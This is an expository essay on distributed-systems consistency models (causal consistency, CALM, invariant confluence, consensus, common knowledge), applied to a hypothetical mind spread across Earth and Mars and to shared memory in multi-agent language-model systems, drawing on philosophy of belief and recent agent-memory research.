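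In *Just-Right Consistency*, Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues (2018) call transactional causal consistency the strongest model compatible with availability, and point out that Attiya and her co-authors considered only single operations. Grouping writes doesn't require a site to wait. If Earth changes both the holder of the ship and the delivery plan, Mars shows the old holder and the old plan until both changes have arrived.

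Almeida (2024), in *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems*, turns the search for a single strongest level into a choice. His CLAM theorem covers practically all types of shared data. If operations never wait for other sites, it shows, four properties cannot all hold:

- **C**losed past: once a site has carried out an operation, nothing can be added to the past that its result was based on.
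- **L**ocal visibility: a site sees its own earlier operations.
- **A**rbitration: one common order of operations settles conflicts for all sites.
- **M**onotonic visibility: an operation that a site has seen stays visible there.

Almeida keeps the last property and uses the name "CAL trilemma" for the choice of which other one to give up. We could apply the options to the ship as follows. Without arbitration, the sites may keep both promises side by side. Without a closed past, Mars can redo its decision at 12:10 as if it had known about Ada and change its record to a refusal, although Ben has already heard a yes. Without local visibility, Mars can make a promise that isn't visible in its own store until the promise has a place in the common order.

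### The costs of tracking causes

COPS needs little extra data, but COPS-GT must store all of a write's dependencies and can delete them only after every site has the relevant writes. Lloyd and colleagues consider a client that makes 100 writes a second. If it takes 6 seconds to confirm that the writes have arrived everywhere, each write carries 600 dependencies. Between Earth and Mars, confirmation would take at least 20 minutes. At the same rate, and if every write concerned a different item, each write would carry 120,000 dependencies, or about 1.4 megabytes at the 12 bytes per dependency required in the COPS-GT tests. After a 16-day conjunction, each would carry about 138 million dependencies.

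Compressed records are smaller but less exact. *GentleRain* (Du, Iorgulescu and colleagues) attaches a single timestamp to each update and needs no messages to check dependencies. It handles more operations than earlier causal stores, but updates take somewhat longer to become visible.

Bailis and colleagues propose recording only the dependencies that an application declares relevant. A mind could similarly list only the beliefs it used as premises, not everything it had read beforehand. This would reduce the data and the waiting, but the guarantee would no longer cover premises the mind had used without noticing.

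A slow machine can cause more trouble than the extra data. Large stores split each copy into portions called *shards*, each held on a different machine. Mehdi, Littley and colleagues (2017), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Causal!*, argue that industry has been reluctant to adopt causal consistency partly because of *slowdown cascades*, in which one slow shard delays the writes it receives, then the writes on other shards that depend on them, and so on. On Mars, a slow machine holding news about bridges could keep readers from seeing the route plans, delivery dates and crew lists that depend on that news, even if the machines storing them work normally.

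They tested this on Eiger, a successor to COPS, with ten machines in Wisconsin and ten in Utah. Normally, the length of the queue of writes waiting to become visible in Utah stayed stable. When they delayed a single shard by 100 milliseconds, the average queue length across all shards kept growing.

Causal consistency may be worth having even if a weaker store rarely breaks causal order. Mehdi and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's eventually consistent store in which fewer than six reads in a million did so. The rate may be higher between planets, where a lost message takes many minutes to replace and other sites have time to act on its consequences. A low rate also doesn't make the errors harmless. An engineering executive at Twitter said the company's biggest problem was a similar one, in which replies arrive before the tweets they answer.

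Mehdi and colleagues' store, Occult, avoids the cascades by leaving the check to the reader. Each machine shows new writes as soon as they arrive, and readers carry a compressed record of what they have seen, so they can recognise when a machine lags behind it. A slow bridge machine then affects only readers who ask about bridges or other items on that machine. With 24-byte records, 0.4 per cent of reads waited for updates they didn't depend on. In a test between Wisconsin and South Carolina, Occult had 8.7 per cent fewer successful operations per second than the eventually consistent store it was based on.

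However, Occult would not give a mind on two planets constant availability. A reader who finds an outdated copy must wait, ask the main copy or accept the outdated answer. Every write also goes to the item's main copy, so the part of the mind on Mars would need 20 minutes to change a belief whose main copy was on Earth.

### Reasons without agreement

Causal consistency can protect any rule of the form "if P, then Q", provided the mind makes Q true before it makes P true. Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a database that comes with a default administrator password and a disabled administrator login. A user first replaces the password and then enables the login. If another site sees the second change without the first, an intruder can log in there with the default password. Under causal consistency, no site sees the second change without the first. If a mind records a rover's repair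 before it writes the plan to send the rover out, no site will see the plan without the record of the repair.

A causally consistent mind therefore never acts on a conclusion without having its recorded premises, but those premises may no longer hold. If Earth later writes "bridge: repaired", Mars may receive this before the Moon's plan to use the tunnel. Mars then has a newer version of the premise than the plan requires, so it releases the plan even though the detour is no longer needed.

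Causal consistency also can't protect a rule that two sites can break together. Shapiro and colleagues describe a patient with a prescription for one box of aspirin. He and an accomplice present it at the same moment in two pharmacies that use different copies of the database. Both pharmacies find one box outstanding, and each hands over a box.

None of the strengthened models prevents the two promises of the ship, which follow the same pattern. Mars isn't holding back any news at 12:04, and its promise to Ben reaches every site with all the reasons behind it, as does Earth's promise to Ada. Causal+ then makes all the sites agree on one holder, but by that time Ada and Ben have each been told that the ship is theirs. According to Shapiro and colleagues, such a conflict can be reliably avoided only by keeping the two operations from running concurrently, so either Earth or Mars would have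 to wait for the other before promising the ship.

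## How much consistency coherent action requires

Earth and Mars can avoid the double promise only if one of them waits, but many of a mind's tasks don't involve such a conflict. How much consistency a mind needs therefore depends on what it is doing. Some philosophers even deny that a single agent needs one consistent set of beliefs.

### Agents with several bodies of belief

David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had once believed that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis attributed the inconsistency to fragmentation, meaning that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and different fragments were active on different occasions.

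In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines Lewis pointing along the tracks when someone on the train asks him which way is north, and across the street when someone asks him on Nassau Street. Lewis follows one sensible map on the train and another on Nassau Street. He doesn't act like somebody with a single, contradictory body of belief, who would think Princeton is geometrically impossible, and it's hard to say how such a person would act.

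Several fragments can also be active at once. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which a student plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. A mind spread across several planets would normally have more than one active fragment.

These cases show only that people are fragmented. Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that fragmentation can be better than unity, even for an agent with unlimited processing power. If one of the agent's ways of forming beliefs is unreliable, keeping the results in a separate fragment stops the errors from spreading. Suppose dust has damaged the cameras on Mars, and the site there keeps detecting obstacles that don't exist. The whole mind would be wrong about them if Earth copied every belief from Mars, but if Earth keeps its own map, at least one site still follows the evidence.

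### An access table for the ship

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such agents with an *access table*. Each row pairs a choice situation with the information immediately available to the agent in that situation. They use the table to predict that the agent will try to satisfy its desires given the information in the row for its present situation.

The following table applies this to the ship. It assumes, as in the swap, that each site keeps whatever news arrived last.

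| Situation | Information available at 12:05 | Information available at 12:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody on Earth asks who is to have the ship | Ada | Ben |
| Somebody on the Moon asks | Ada | Ben |
| Somebody on Mars asks | Ben | Ada |

Ada gets her boarding papers if she asks the Earth site for them at 12:05, but not if she asks at 12:15. The statement "the mind believes that Ada is to have the ship and believes that Ben is" fits both times, so we can't use it to predict what happens to her. Elga and Rayo make the same point with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness who did the reverse would also have contradictory beliefs about the beard, and only the rows would distinguish the two.

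Each row resembles a read at one site, because it gives the value that a query there would return. But rows don't have to correspond to places or to parts of the agent's machinery. Elga and Rayo's Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't recall her name when he hears the number. Describing him takes two rows for one stored fact. A consistency model wouldn't capture the difference between them, because it treats anything stored at a site as always retrievable there.

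Egan points out that a full account of a fragmented agent must also specify which evidence changes which fragment. The tables don't specify this, but a consistency model does part of it for a spread-out mind by specifying which writes each row has to reflect. Under causal consistency, for example, the row for the route on Mars can't change to "tunnel" before the row for the bridge reflects Earth's news.

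Elga and Rayo also warn against making the situations too specific. A table with a separate row for every question at every moment would explain nothing, because it would fit any behaviour. In a spread-out mind, distance justifies some of the divisions regardless of how the mind behaves. Earth and Mars need separate rows for the ship at 12:05 because no message could have brought them into agreement by then.

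### Why intentions need more

In *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo argue that rationality often requires ordinary agents to pursue trains of thought that make their minds more unified, though it doesn't require them to know every logical consequence of what they believe. A fragmented agent may overlook what it knows or accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But unifying a spread-out mind takes time, because its parts have to compare beliefs.

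Michael Bratman sets a stricter standard for intentions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he holds that a rational agent's intentions should be jointly consistent, meaning that the agent could carry out all of them if its beliefs were true. He requires this because plans coordinate action, and an agent relies on its settled plans when it makes new ones. A mind can use two inconsistent maps of Princeton for different walks, but two conflicting plans for one ship can't both succeed, and the mind may already have hired a crew for each.

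At 12:05, the intention at each site, Earth and Mars, fits everything that site believes. Each site meets Bratman's standard on its own, but the mind as a whole does not. Applying the standard to the whole mind extends his theory. It also requires a consistency that the mind can't check at 12:05, because neither site has heard of the other's plan.

Bratman does allow an agent to pursue two goals that it can't achieve together. In his example, somebody plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both. The player may reasonably try for both to improve the chance of hitting one, but doesn't intend to hit both. Similarly, Earth and Mars could each look for a buyer for the ship. They have to coordinate only before one of them closes a sale.

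Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency is a separate requirement on intentions. He argues in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) that when intentions conflict, the fault lies in the individual intentions, since an agent has no reason to keep one that will fail. On either view, the mind has a reason to prevent the double promise.

### Conclusions that more evidence can't overturn

Suppose inspection drones photograph the ship's hull and send 100 images to each site. If the Moon site finds a crack, it can announce this immediately, because the other 200 images can't change that finding. If it finds none, it can't announce that the hull is sound, because one of the other images may show a crack.

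The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") generalises this difference. As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain it, a program P is *monotonic* if, for all sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

The CALM theorem states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more input can add conclusions but never remove any. "Consistent" here means that the final conclusions don't depend on the order in which the inputs arrive, a property called *confluence*.

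Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two jobs, detecting deadlocks in a database and deleting unused objects from memory. A database is deadlocked if its transactions are waiting for each other in a circle, so any machine that finds such a circle can report it without checking with the others. Deleting an object requires establishing that no chain of references leads to it. A machine that finds no such chain still has to check with the others, because one of them may have a record of one.

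The "if" half of the theorem is easy to prove. For the "only if" half, Tom Ameloot and colleagues had to separate coordination from the ordinary exchange of data. By their definition, a program needs coordination if it has to send messages however the inputs are distributed, even when one machine holds them all. If Earth had all 300 images, it could find a crack without sending any messages, but to conclude that the hull was sound, it would still have to ask the other sites whether they had more images. Waiting for data that the conclusion depends on therefore isn't coordination in the theorem's sense, although waiting for an image from Mars takes just as long.

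A mind can avoid some of this asking by telling its sites what to expect. If the images are numbered 1 to 300, Earth can tell when it has seen them all. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that sites can do some apparently non-monotonic reasoning without coordination if they can conclude that certain facts don't exist. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar method for online shopping. The customer's checkout message lists all earlier changes to the cart, and each server waits until it has received them.

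The proof assumes that messages may take any length of time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that the "only if" half fails for machines that work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to one another. Synchronised sites can draw conclusions from the absence of a message. If every site had to report cracks by noon over a reliable link, Earth could conclude shortly after 12:10 that Mars had found none. However, Hellerstein and Alvaro count the barriers that keep such rounds in step as coordination, so these sites may still be coordinating through their timetable.

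The theorem also gives a reason to record memories rather than beliefs. Updating a belief may overturn conclusions drawn from its old value, while a log of memories only grows. But a question about the present state of a bridge still isn't monotonic, because a later entry in the log can change the answer.

### Changes that stay valid when merged

Confluence is too strict a standard for many decisions. A mind that always sells its ship to whoever asks first is acting coherently, but it isn't confluent, since the buyer depends on the order of the requests. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025), which gives a more general proof of CALM, argues that confluence should be part of the definition of coordination-freeness and not of consistency.

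In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (2014), Peter Bailis and colleagues instead ask whether the stores still obey a given rule after they merge. Their test works as follows:

1. Start from a shared state that obeys the rule.
2. Let two sites make changes separately, as long as each site's own copy still obeys the rule.
3. Merge the two copies and check the rule again.

If the merged state always obeys the rule, the changes are *invariant confluent*, and the sites can make them without coordination. Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. If the merged state can break the rule, no design can let every site act without waiting, bring the copies into agreement and always keep the rule.

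Gathering evidence passes the test if the rule is "every recorded conclusion has its supporting observation on record" and sites can only add entries. Merging keeps all the entries, so no conclusion loses its support. If sites can also delete observations, gathering evidence fails the test. Earth might delete a faulty image while Mars is drawing a conclusion from it, and the merged store would then contain the conclusion without the image.

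The double promise fails too. Suppose the rule is that the ship can be promised to at most one person. If Earth promises it to Ada and Mars promises it to Ben, each copy contains one promise and satisfies the rule, but the merged copy contains two and breaks it.

The result depends on how the mind merges its stores and how it words the rule. If merging kept only the earlier promise, the store would always satisfy "at most one person has a promise". But Ben would still have heard a yes, so the rule that matters to him, "everybody who has heard a yes gets a ship", would be broken.

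A mind may sometimes decide that breaking a rule does less harm than waiting. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention online shops that sell an item without first checking that it is in stock, then send an apology and a coupon if it has run out. Alternatively, Mars could tell Ben at 12:04 only that he is on the list of people who want the ship, since every site can add names to such a list without conflict. Mars could then give him a definite answer at 12:24, after asking Earth.

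### Agreeing on one plan

Choosing one holder for the ship is a *consensus* problem. Every working site must eventually decide, all must decide on the same value, and some site must have proposed that value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee this if messages can take any length of time and even one site may fail. Practical algorithms such as Paxos never let two sites decide differently, but they might not reach a decision while messages are late.

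Consensus protocols usually require approval from a majority, here two of the three sites. Any two majorities share at least one site, which can stop them from making conflicting decisions. Earth and the Moon could therefore agree on Ada even during a conjunction, but Mars couldn't make a binding decision alone.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends CALM to problems with several acceptable outcomes and identifies the decisions that need such care. Hellerstein calls a decision a *commitment* if it rules out an outcome that none of the remaining outcomes includes. Choosing Ada is a commitment because no later outcome can include "Ben alone is to have the ship". Adding Ben to a list of interested people is not a commitment, because the list can still grow to include anybody else.

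His election example shows how much can depend on the wording of an announcement. Three voters each cast one unchangeable ballot, and two votes decide the result. Once Ada has two votes, her win is certain without the third. If Ada and Ben have one vote each, "no winner yet" is also safe to announce, because any later result can add to it. But if every announcement has to be final, announcing "no winner" requires a commitment to close the polls.

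Hellerstein also explains why engineers often place a consensus log in front of a replicated store. Once the sites agree on the order of the entries, each can work through the log by itself, and a longer log only adds results. Further locks in the store would be pure overhead. A mind could similarly agree on "the ship goes to Ada" and let each site work out the consequences for crews and docks. Agreeing on the order can be wasteful if the order makes no difference, for example if one entry changes the ship's colour and the other its name.

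### Acting at the same moment

Some tasks require more than a common plan. Suppose telescopes on Earth and Mars each have enough coolant for one observation, and the results are useful only if both observe at the same time. Earth proposes 18:00, but any message may get lost.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed this kind of problem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), using the story of two generals who must attack together and can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Assume that a procedure guarantees that either both telescopes observe at the same time or neither does, and that neither observes if no message gets through. The argument then runs as follows:

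1. Of all the runs in which both telescopes observe, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived.
2. Suppose the last one to arrive went from Earth to Mars. Repeat the run, but let that message and all later ones get lost.
3. Earth has received exactly the same messages as before, so it still observes.
4. The guarantee then requires Mars to observe as well. Both telescopes have now observed with one delivered message fewer, although we had chosen a run with the smallest possible number.

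If the last message went from Mars to Earth, the same argument applies with the sites exchanged. A procedure with this guarantee can therefore never let the telescopes observe.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if every site knows it, every site knows that every site knows it, and so on without end. Simultaneous action requires common knowledge. If the procedure guarantees that the sites act together, Earth knows when it observes that Mars is observing too, and Mars knows the same about Earth. Both also know the procedure, so each knows that the other knows, and so on through every level. But each message adds only one level. Mars learns of the plan from Earth's proposal, Earth learns from Mars's reply that Mars knows, and Mars doesn't know that its reply arrived until it hears from Earth again.

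Belonging to one mind doesn't help the sites, even if they run identical programs. Each can predict exactly how the other would respond to any message, but can't tell which messages have reached the other.

Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge that are enough for less exact coordination:

| Kind | What every site can rely on | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | All sites learn the fact within a time ε of one another | Acting within ε of one another |
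| Eventual common knowledge | All sites learn the fact sooner or later | Acting sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Every site knows the fact when its own clock shows a set time | Acting at the same clock reading |

Sites can attain these if their messages are certain to arrive, and to arrive before the agreed moment if there is one. Suppose the link is reliable and the clocks agree to within 0.3 seconds. At noon, Earth can propose observing at 18:00. Each telescope then starts when its own clock shows 18:00, so they start at most 0.3 seconds apart. If messages may get lost, even a guarantee that Mars will eventually observe is impossible, by the same argument.

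A mind can still make failure unlikely. If each copy of a message independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost, sending six copies leaves a one in a million chance that none arrives. During a conjunction, however, all six might get lost together. An order to call off an observation may also get lost if it is sent over the same link. A plan that both sites had before they separated, such as "observe every Friday at 18:00", needs no messages, provided that neither site may change it alone.

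### Rights divided in advance

The mind can also decide in advance which site may make which promises. Suppose it owns ten ships, and Earth may promise only ships 1 to 5 and Mars only ships 6 to 10. Each site can then say yes immediately, even during a partition, and the mind never promises the same ship twice. This arrangement passes the test of Bailis and colleagues because the sites never add promises for the same ship. It also meets Bratman's standard with respect to the ships, since any plan Earth makes for its ships is compatible with any plan Mars makes for its own.

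Each promise is still a commitment in Hellerstein's sense. It needs no coordination because only one site can make it. The sites had to agree on the division beforehand, but no customer had to wait for that.

The disadvantage is that Earth may run out of ships while Mars has some to spare. Earth can then ask for another:

1. At 12:00, Earth asks Mars for the right to promise ship 6.
2. At 12:10, Mars removes ship 6 from its own list and then sends the right to Earth.
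3. At 12:20, Earth receives the right and may promise the ship.

Mars must give up the right before sending it, or both sites could use it at once. If the message gets lost, neither site can promise ship 6 until Mars resends it, so the mind may lose a customer, but it doesn't break a promise. Mars could also send spare rights before Earth runs out, which would avoid the wait if it predicted demand correctly.

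Database engineers use a similar method for quantities, called *escrow*, which Patrick O'Neil described in 1986. If the mind has 10 tonnes of fuel for sale, each site may sell 5. Unlike ships, tonnes of fuel are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which ones a site sells.

Dividing the rights in advance doesn't help with a decision that needs rights from both sites. If a customer on Earth wants seven ships, Earth has to reserve at least two from Mars. If a customer on Mars wants seven at the same time, each site might set aside its own five and wait for the other. The sites would then have to agree on who comes first. A single ship can't be split, but the mind can give one site the only right to promise it and pass that right back and forth.

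### The weakest level for each task

In the table below, the levels apply between sites. A level is "sufficient" if it prevents the error in question. Sequential consistency and linearizability still require waiting, so not every site can answer immediately under them.

| Task | Weakest sufficient level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a rover on Mars by a map that only Mars changes | None | No other site needs to read or change the map |
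| Find out whether any image shows a crack | Eventual consistency, if merging loses nothing | More images can't overturn the discovery |
| Establish that no image shows a crack | Eventual consistency, if the site knows which images to expect; otherwise it must also ask every site | One missing image could overturn the conclusion |
| Continue a train of thought at another site | The four session guarantees | The train of thought needs what it has already read and written |
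| Follow a plan only when its reasons are available | Causal consistency | The premises must be visible before the conclusion |
| Promise ships from a share fixed in advance | Eventual consistency, with an up-to-date list at the site that owns the share | No other site can promise the same ships |
| Promise the only ship, or settle on one plan | Sequential consistency, with the check and the change in one operation | All sites must agree on which attempt came first |
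| Sell fuel without cutting into a reserve that other sites can change | Serializability | The decision depends on two items that must fit together |
| Answer somebody who may have heard the news elsewhere | Linearizability | The answer must reflect every change completed before the question |
| Observe at the same moment on two planets | No level is enough | The sites also need messages that are certain to arrive and synchronised clocks |

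## Plans made from outdated information in language-model agents

Teams of *language-model agents* already share memory, though each agent thinks separately. Such an agent is a program in which a language model reads information, decides what to do and uses tools, such as a booking system or a code editor. Researchers describe these teams in terms borrowed from data storage. For example, *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a protocol that keeps the caches of a computer's processors in agreement, and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole run as a transaction. Whether or not a team could count as one mind, its members can promise the same ship twice even when they all run on the same computer.

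### Reading, generating, writing

An agent that uses shared memory works in a three-phase cycle. It first reads the items it needs. The model then generates a plan or an answer, which often takes seconds or minutes. Finally, the agent writes the result to memory or acts on it.

Suppose two agents share a single, up-to-date record of who has been promised the ship. At 12:00:00 the first agent reads that nobody has and starts composing an offer to Ada. At 12:00:10 the second agent reads the same, and at 12:00:30 it promises the ship to Ben. The first agent finishes at 12:00:40 and promises the ship to Ada. No message was late, but the first agent's information had been out of date for ten seconds when it acted. The time it spent generating the offer had the same effect as the signal delay between Earth and Mars.

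Database transactions usually finish too quickly for this to happen often. If other agents change an item at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change during a one-millisecond transaction is about two in a million. During a 30-second generation it is about 5 per cent, and if the agent relies on ten such items, the chance that at least one changes is 39 per cent. According to *MemTX* (2026), existing agent memories settle competing writes by keeping the last one or letting a language model merge them. Keeping the last write would silently replace Ben with Ada.

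Overlapping work is common among coding agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents proposed to software projects and found that 79.4 per cent were open at the same time as another agent-written change. Many overlaps are harmless. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 716 pairs of changes and found conflicting text in 167, though its sample deliberately over-represents pairs from different kinds of agent. *Claim Plane* (2026) compared parallel and sequential work on pairs of coding tasks. When the tasks conflicted, agents working in parallel passed 3 of 45 trials, compared with 27 of 45 for agents working one after the other. Both arrangements passed 18 of 45 when the tasks didn't conflict.

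### Khan's five levels

Khan (2026) formally modeled the cycle in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. The model's history is a log of completed cycles. Each entry lists what the agent read and wrote, when it read and wrote, and which tools it could see at the start and end of the cycle. All the agents share one store, and all of a cycle's writes appear there at the same time.

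The basic failure is *stale generation*. Agent A reads an item, another agent B writes a different value to it, and A finishes without taking this into account:

A reads < B writes < A writes.

In the ship example, the three times are 12:00:00, 12:00:30 and 12:00:40. A's information has to remain valid until A writes, so an accurate snapshot at the start doesn't prevent the failure.

Khan defines three more failures and arranges them in a chain of levels. Each level excludes one failure more than the level before.

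| Level | Failure it adds to the excluded ones | Example | How Khan ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | | With live agents |
| L1 | Stale generation | An agent books a flight for 14 June, although the user changed the date to 21 June while it was drafting the booking | With live agents |
| L2 | Causal cascade | An agent carries out a plan, a supervisor withdraws the plan, and the result stays on record as valid | By replaying the content of real sessions |
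| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | An agent orders a new database and then live traffic to it, but the traffic starts first | On artificial schedules, and on real sequences of tool calls with simulated effects |
| L4 | Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before it finishes | On artificial schedules |

The four failures in the chain can be excluded in 24 different orders, and Khan chose this one for practical reasons. Another failure, *split view*, occurs when two agents read different values from different copies, as Earth and Mars do. It can't arise in a single store, so Khan treats it in a separate model, outside the chain.

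Khan ran the agents' content through the L2 program after their sessions had finished, although he describes the L2 test as live. In 120 of 600 sessions the supervisor had withdrawn the plan. The unprotected version left an invalid result on record in all 120. The L2 version left none, because by design it cancels everything that depends on a withdrawn plan.

The L3 test used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, which starts all the tool calls of one turn at the same time. In 24 of 33 turns with several calls, the effects occurred in the wrong order, although the transcript listed the calls correctly. Making each call wait for the previous one removed all 24 errors.

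### How often it happens and what prevention costs

Khan measured stale generation in three kinds of task, with 100 GPT-4o sessions for each, and later repeated the measurement with and without protection.

| Task | How the agents work | First run | Repeat | With locking | With snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | The planner finishes before the executor starts | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
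| Triage | Three agents handle a ticket, and their reads overlap | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Edit-review | Both agents read a document before either writes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed the first and last tasks to produce rates near 0 and 100 per cent, so these figures only show that his detector can distinguish the two cases. Even the 35 per cent rate comes from one arrangement of three agents, so it can't serve as an estimate for agents in general.

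Under locking, an agent reserves the items it needs before reading them, and the system refuses other agents access to them. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports that several commercial coding tools already let agents claim files in a similar way. Under Khan's version of snapshot isolation, an agent works without a reservation, and before it writes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. The remaining 3 per cent arose because this version skipped the check for agents that wrote nothing but still relayed a decision.

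With locking, the triage task cost about 1.6 times as much as it did unprotected with GPT-4o, and under 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking made little difference to the cost of the other two tasks. Snapshot isolation used about 8 per cent more tokens (the units of text providers charge for) in a matched comparison on plan-execute, where Khan simulated a 5 per cent chance of failure at each write. The cost depends on how often agents have to start again. In a separate test with heavy competition, each abandoned attempt added roughly the cost of one generation.

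These overheads don't include lost work. In edit-review, both methods avoided stale reviews only because they discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session.

The model also assumes *deterministic generation*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Real language models vary in their output, so an agent might have written the same text even if it had seen the new value. Khan's proofs about which failures each level excludes don't need this assumption, but the claim that a stale read caused a bad decision does. He therefore gave agents the fresh value and checked whether they decided differently. A reviewer decided differently in all 43 cases, an engineer who could also consult the original ticket in 18 of 33, and an editor who wrote a text without relying on the stored one in none of 100. In all of these cases, the item was still empty when the agent first read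 it.

Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. Khan found no stale generation in 600 logs from a public collection, but few of those logs contained the necessary pattern of shared reads and writes. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of a standard design with a shared workspace, and in none of 500 sessions without one. Khan found no deployed framework that keeps an old snapshot throughout a long generation. A simpler failure, the lost update, does occur in practice. When four agents added text to one shared block in Letta, another agent framework, 18 of 24 additions disappeared.

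Khan is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper is a preprint. Others can run the machine-checked proofs he supplies, but he designed the tasks and made the measurements himself.

### How much of a definition this supplies

In March 2026, three months before Khan's preprint, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that multi-agent memory consistency "has not been formally defined". They say a definition should specify when one agent's writes become visible to others and in what order, and how an agent reconciles conflicting or outdated records when it reads them. They consider both parts harder to specify for agents than for processors, because agents store plans and evidence as well as simple values, rarely declare what depends on what, and can disagree about meaning.

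Khan answers much of the first part for a single store. Each of his levels defines which histories it allows, and his programs can check a log for violations. But the levels don't specify how far several copies may differ, which is the main question for a mind with distant sites.

He hardly addresses the second part. His detector compares stored values as text, so it treats "14 June" and "a week before 21 June" as different. It also misses contradictions between separate items if each is up to date, and it can check only recorded reads.

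### Corrected memory, outdated plan

A planner stores a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's requirements. The customer cancels, which creates version 4. Another agent then retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirements, and ships the order anyway. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, use this case to distinguish two conditions:

- *Observation currency*: the agent's own copies match the latest versions.
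- *Derivation currency*: the versions from which the plan was made are still the latest.

The shipping agent meets the first condition but not the second. Every consistency level from eventual consistency to strict serializability permits its mistake, which can happen even when the planner, the customer and the shipping agent act strictly one after another and each read returns the latest value. Khan's L4 permits it too, since the planner had finished before the cancellation and nobody withdrew the plan. Mars made the same mistake when it received "bridge: repaired" and still followed the older plan to use the tunnel. Keeping the store consistent doesn't prevent this, so the mind also needs a rule that a plan lapses when its premises change.

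Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any checks. Only three of the agents that carried out the plans had an outdated copy of the requirements, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirements and still took the wrong action. Because the researchers defined this measure after looking at the runs, they treat the result only as motivation for further tests.

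The researchers next tested S-Bus, an existing checker that compares what an agent has read with the current versions. S-Bus caught all 30 changes when the same session made and executed the plan. When another agent inherited the plan, S-Bus caught none of 30, because that agent had read only the new requirements. It caught all 30 once the researchers supplied the versions on which the plan was based.

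Their own program, PlanFence, stores this information with the plan:

1. Whoever stores a plan attaches links to the exact versions of its inputs.
2. Before an important action, PlanFence follows the links back to the inputs that the application has declared relevant.
3. It asks the owner of each input for the current version.
4. If an input has changed, the agent may make one new plan, which PlanFence checks again. If that check fails too, it blocks the action.

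In 30 live workflows with five agents, the researchers changed a requirement after the planning phase. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a central store that kept the same links. A method that only refreshed the memory completed none, largely because it did so after the agent had chosen its action. A variant that refreshed the memory earlier also completed none. The agent chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs, but an auditing agent with old information then undid its work.

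PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds over simulated mobile connections, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, and was at least as fast as PlanFence when there was at most one change per action. With two relevant changes a second and two seconds of replanning, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials because each new plan was already outdated. It blocked none when unrelated items changed equally often.

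Another approach, used in *PLACEMEM* (2026), starts from a corrected fact and follows recorded links to the summaries and other results built on it, so that agents stop using them. Both approaches miss dependencies that nobody recorded. An agent may also have loaded the old fact into its *context*, the text its model is working from. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that one system controls what agents can retrieve but has not been shown to remove information they have already loaded.

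### What a log has to record

A corrected record doesn't show whether an agent acted on the correction. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, give the example of a purchasing agent that must cancel an order after learning that the order's approval has been withdrawn. They call execution consistent if the agents fulfil such duties. A judge can return a verdict of "no violation", "violation" or "undetermined". A cancellation missing from the log, for example, counts as a violation only if the log would have recorded it.

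The researchers used 450 pairs of runs to test which evidence these verdicts require. Human annotators, who saw the full evidence, gave the two runs opposite verdicts in 398 pairs. In one pair, both runs made the same security repair, but a later change undid it in the first run. When the researchers removed one kind of evidence, such as whether a message had arrived or whether a repair had lasted, the records of the two runs became identical in 328 of the 398 pairs. Restoring that evidence made the runs distinguishable again in 321 of them. These numbers are high partly because the researchers assigned each pair to the kind of evidence it was meant to test. But even a more intelligent judge couldn't distinguish two runs whose records are identical.

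In 360 logs from other sources, annotators found 43 runs with violations. In 29 of these, an agent relied on an unsupported assumption, and in 8 it overstated the evidence. Acting on outdated information can therefore explain only a small part of the violations.

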